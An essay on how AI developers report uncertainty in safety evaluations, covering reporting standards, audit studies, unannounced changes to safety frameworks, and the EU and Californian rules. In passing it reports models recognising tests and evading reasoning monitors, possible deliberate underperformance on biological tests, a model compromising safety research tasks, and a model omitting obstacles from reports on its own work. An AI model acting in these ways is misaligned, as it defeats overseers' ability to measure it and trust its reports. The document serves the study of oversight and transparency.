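| Missing evidence | Yes, in limitations and comments on test awareness | Partly, with margins of error for some tests | Full details of tools, prompts and number of runs |
| Model spread | Barely | Seldom | Answers from other defensible risk models |
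| Value uncertainty | Only as the cost of safeguards | Partly, through false alarms | How much blocked work a prevented attack is worth |
| Institutional disagreement | Sometimes, through outside tests | Partly, through outsiders' results | How far outsiders' conclusions differ from the developer's |

Developers report missing evidence more often than other kinds of uncertainty, but reporting it doesn't correct for it. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its scores on some biological tests also fell slightly. Thezvi worries that models may deliberately do badly on such tests, which a margin of error would not reveal.

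Developers give model spread the least attention. Anthropic's August report includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. But defending one set of threat models doesn't show what other analysts' models would imply. METR did report this when it gave a range for the acceleration of research.

Value uncertainty appears mainly when developers describe the drawbacks of their safeguards. Infobae reports that OpenAI accepts that its new restrictions hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Anthropic compares its classifiers' false alarms from one model to the next. Neither company appears to publish how much weight it gives to blocked legitimate work, so outsiders can't tell whether they would make the same trade-off.

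On institutional disagreement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic wrote in September that METR's external tests were "consistent with" its own assessment of automated research. That phrase can mean full agreement or the kind of partial agreement METR expressed in its longer reviews.

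Google DeepMind's reporting is harder to compare because the detailed studies of it date from 2025. One found that, of three reports, only Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for a test of virology skills, but that it omitted human experts' scores. Another study, described below, scored four Google documents on how well they explained the context of their evaluations, with averages from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google combines automated tests with human attempts to break its safeguards, but not how it treats uncertainty in the results.

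### Measuring reports against a standard

Some researchers have proposed a checklist for these reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to develop a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological skill. Several of its criteria deal directly with uncertainty. A report should

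- say in advance which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability
- give measures of uncertainty and the number of runs
- report results under alternative test conditions
- state what evidence would show that its conclusion is wrong
- describe notable disagreements over how to interpret the results.

These criteria cover missing evidence and disagreement fairly well. They cover model spread only partly, since changing the test conditions doesn't change the model that connects a score to harm. They don't cover how the developer weighs harms against benefits. STREAM is also limited to the quality of reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully describing a poor test.

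*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, then resolved disagreements with a third. All three had helped write STREAM. The companies could object before the scores became final. The reports came out before STREAM did, so low scores don't mean that a company ignored an agreed standard.

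Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Individual reports did much worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve a lot by copying one another's reporting practices. But no report even partly met the other seven criteria, which include giving full details of elicitation and stating concrete conditions under which the company would give up its conclusion.

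The study also shows how a missing detail can hide a change in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they picked one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder version, in which a model has to find all the correct answers. When they later ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier version could register. A confidence interval around 59% would not have revealed this, but a sentence about the change of format might have warned readers.

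The meaning of a score can also depend on what it is compared with. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether the model is dangerous than a more precise score would be.

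### Limitations are easier to find than assumptions

The same pattern appears in a wider set of reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive).

| What the report explains | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope of the evaluation | 1.25 |
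| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Evaluators' access and resources | 0.35 |
| How evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Evaluators evidently find it easier to admit that a test has limits than to list its assumptions. Yet readers need those assumptions to judge model spread. For example, a critic can test the assumption that attackers can't retrain the system, whereas a caveat such as "our tests may miss some capabilities" applies to nearly every model.

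*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers AI benchmarks in general, not just safety tests. It uses software to collect published results and check what information comes with them, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the setting that controls randomness in the model's answers. For a typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the recommended documentation was available. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same results, developers supplied none of the basic details and outsiders supplied 16.6%.

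These figures may overstate how much developers leave out, because some blanks in the database could mean that the software missed a detail. Another finding, which doesn't depend on such details, is that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so nobody can estimate how much those scores vary between institutions. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

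### Changes that developers don't announce

Even a clear threshold doesn't help much if a developer can move it without telling anyone. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, he checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about it.

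He calls a change *announced* if the account identifies it and says which way the commitment moved. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or others like it, without giving the direction or substance. It is *silent* if the account doesn't mention it at all. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

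On the strict measure, 64% of the changes went unannounced, with a 95% interval from 59% to 69%. On the lenient measure, 30% did. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, 70% of the weakenings went unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

These are the judgements of one researcher, Zhu, who designed the coding rules and reviewed 244 of the 710 items after one of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. No other person coded the items independently. Zhu's review mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the lenient rate, so he doesn't appear to have been trying to inflate it. A weaker commitment isn't necessarily worse, since a company may have good reason to drop a test that no longer measures anything useful.

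Publishing a marked-up copy of each revision seems a fairly easy remedy. Anthropic has done this for every revision of its main framework since version 2.2. In the one revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Without it, readers would have missed two of the five by the strict measure. Anthropic's August risk report also has sections on its changed thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. A model can fall below a revised threshold without becoming any safer, so readers comparing two reports need to know about such changes.

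### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal rule about uncertainty. Companies that sign it must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of the risk, about the assessment (for instance, because testers may not have brought out everything the model can do) and about how well safeguards work. It must be "appropriate", but the code doesn't specify its size. A developer can comply without publishing a probability, because the code also allows a score or a matrix.

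Signatories must also keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. These Californian duties cover commitments and the reasons for changing them, but don't require a confidence interval or a margin of any particular size.

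Zhu argues that when a developer revises its framework, both jurisdictions should require a list of the changes as well as the reasons for them. A developer can now explain its reasons in a paragraph without listing what it changed. The list would help outsiders check whether the developer had reduced its safety margin, though they would still need to know how it calculated that margin.

### A proposed code of norms

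Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a voluntary code called the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). He argues that safety research needs stricter standards of evidence than ordinary AI research because it has to show what a system won't do in the worst case, rather than what it can do on average. The code has eight principles, a three-level scoring scheme, and a four-level disclosure ladder meant to reconcile openness with security and commercial secrecy. The code aims to make claims easy to audit and doesn't certify any system as safe.

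Under one principle, Reflexive Uncertainty Accounting, researchers should keep a structured register of uncertainties and quantify the remaining risk. In the release case, the register would include both the analysts' dispute about new gangs and the margin of error on the test score. Another principle is independent verification.

Navaie's first results suggest that researchers are far from meeting these standards. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, nine substantively discussed the remaining risk or uncertainty, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. In a separate audit of eight papers, scores for structured uncertainty accounting were close to zero. Both samples are tiny and consist of research papers, not system cards, but the results resemble Staufer and colleagues'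 finding that authors acknowledge limitations in prose but seldom set out their uncertainties in a form that others can check.

No developer, journal or funder is known to have adopted the code. Navaie expects early adopters to be at a disadvantage, because a laboratory that documents its doubts thoroughly may look less safe than a rival that doesn't. Journals, funders or regulators could solve this by holding everyone to the same requirements. The code would still leave value uncertainty largely to others, since recording a disagreement about a trade-off in a register doesn't determine whose weighting should count.

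### Why developers leave things out

Developers have good security reasons to withhold some details. An example question about making a weapon could help an attacker, and a public question may end up in the training data of the next model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a workable compromise in which the developer leaves out the sensitive detail, shows it to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. But security can't explain most of the gaps in reporting, because an attacker would learn very little from details such as the number of times a company ran a test.

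Limited time and resources explain more of these omissions. Developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, and every new checklist adds work. Ghosh and colleagues built their software partly because researchers rarely fill in forms that duplicate what they have written elsewhere. But some improvements would take only minutes. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could often copy missing facts, such as the number of questions, from the paper that introduced the benchmark. Repeating an expensive test with ten different scaffolds would take far more time and money.

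The methods are also immature. Earlier studies found that developers usually knew what to document but lacked time or support, whereas Tang and colleagues found that their interviewees often didn't know what anyone could measure. Anthropic argued in November that tests with a single prompt may not show how models behave in longer conversations, according to Business Standard. A developer may therefore have good reason not to give a precise probability, but it should still report how it ran the test, because readers need those details most when the methods are unreliable.

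Critics, including the Norwegian research institute Simula, suspect that developers choose what to emphasise. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The card also reported the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that Anthropic put this and other setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and thought Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contaminated tests and comparisons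 with other models.

Anthropic did publish the unfavourable finding, so the complaint is about emphasis, not concealment. Developers also sometimes volunteer bad news. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 Astra in early tests at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and that it more often failed to mention obstacles when reporting on its own work. Anthropic raised its own risk rating.

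The difference Zhu found between weakened and strengthened commitments is harder to explain as an oversight. If staff simply forgot to list some changes, they should have forgotten both kinds about equally often. But in seven of the eight revisions where he could make the comparison, weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones. This is what one would expect if companies prefer to publicise favourable changes, but it doesn't show that anyone set out to hide the others, since public relations staff may simply pick the changes that sound best. A complete list of changes would solve the problem in either case. It would take little work and reveal no secrets, because the new framework is already public.
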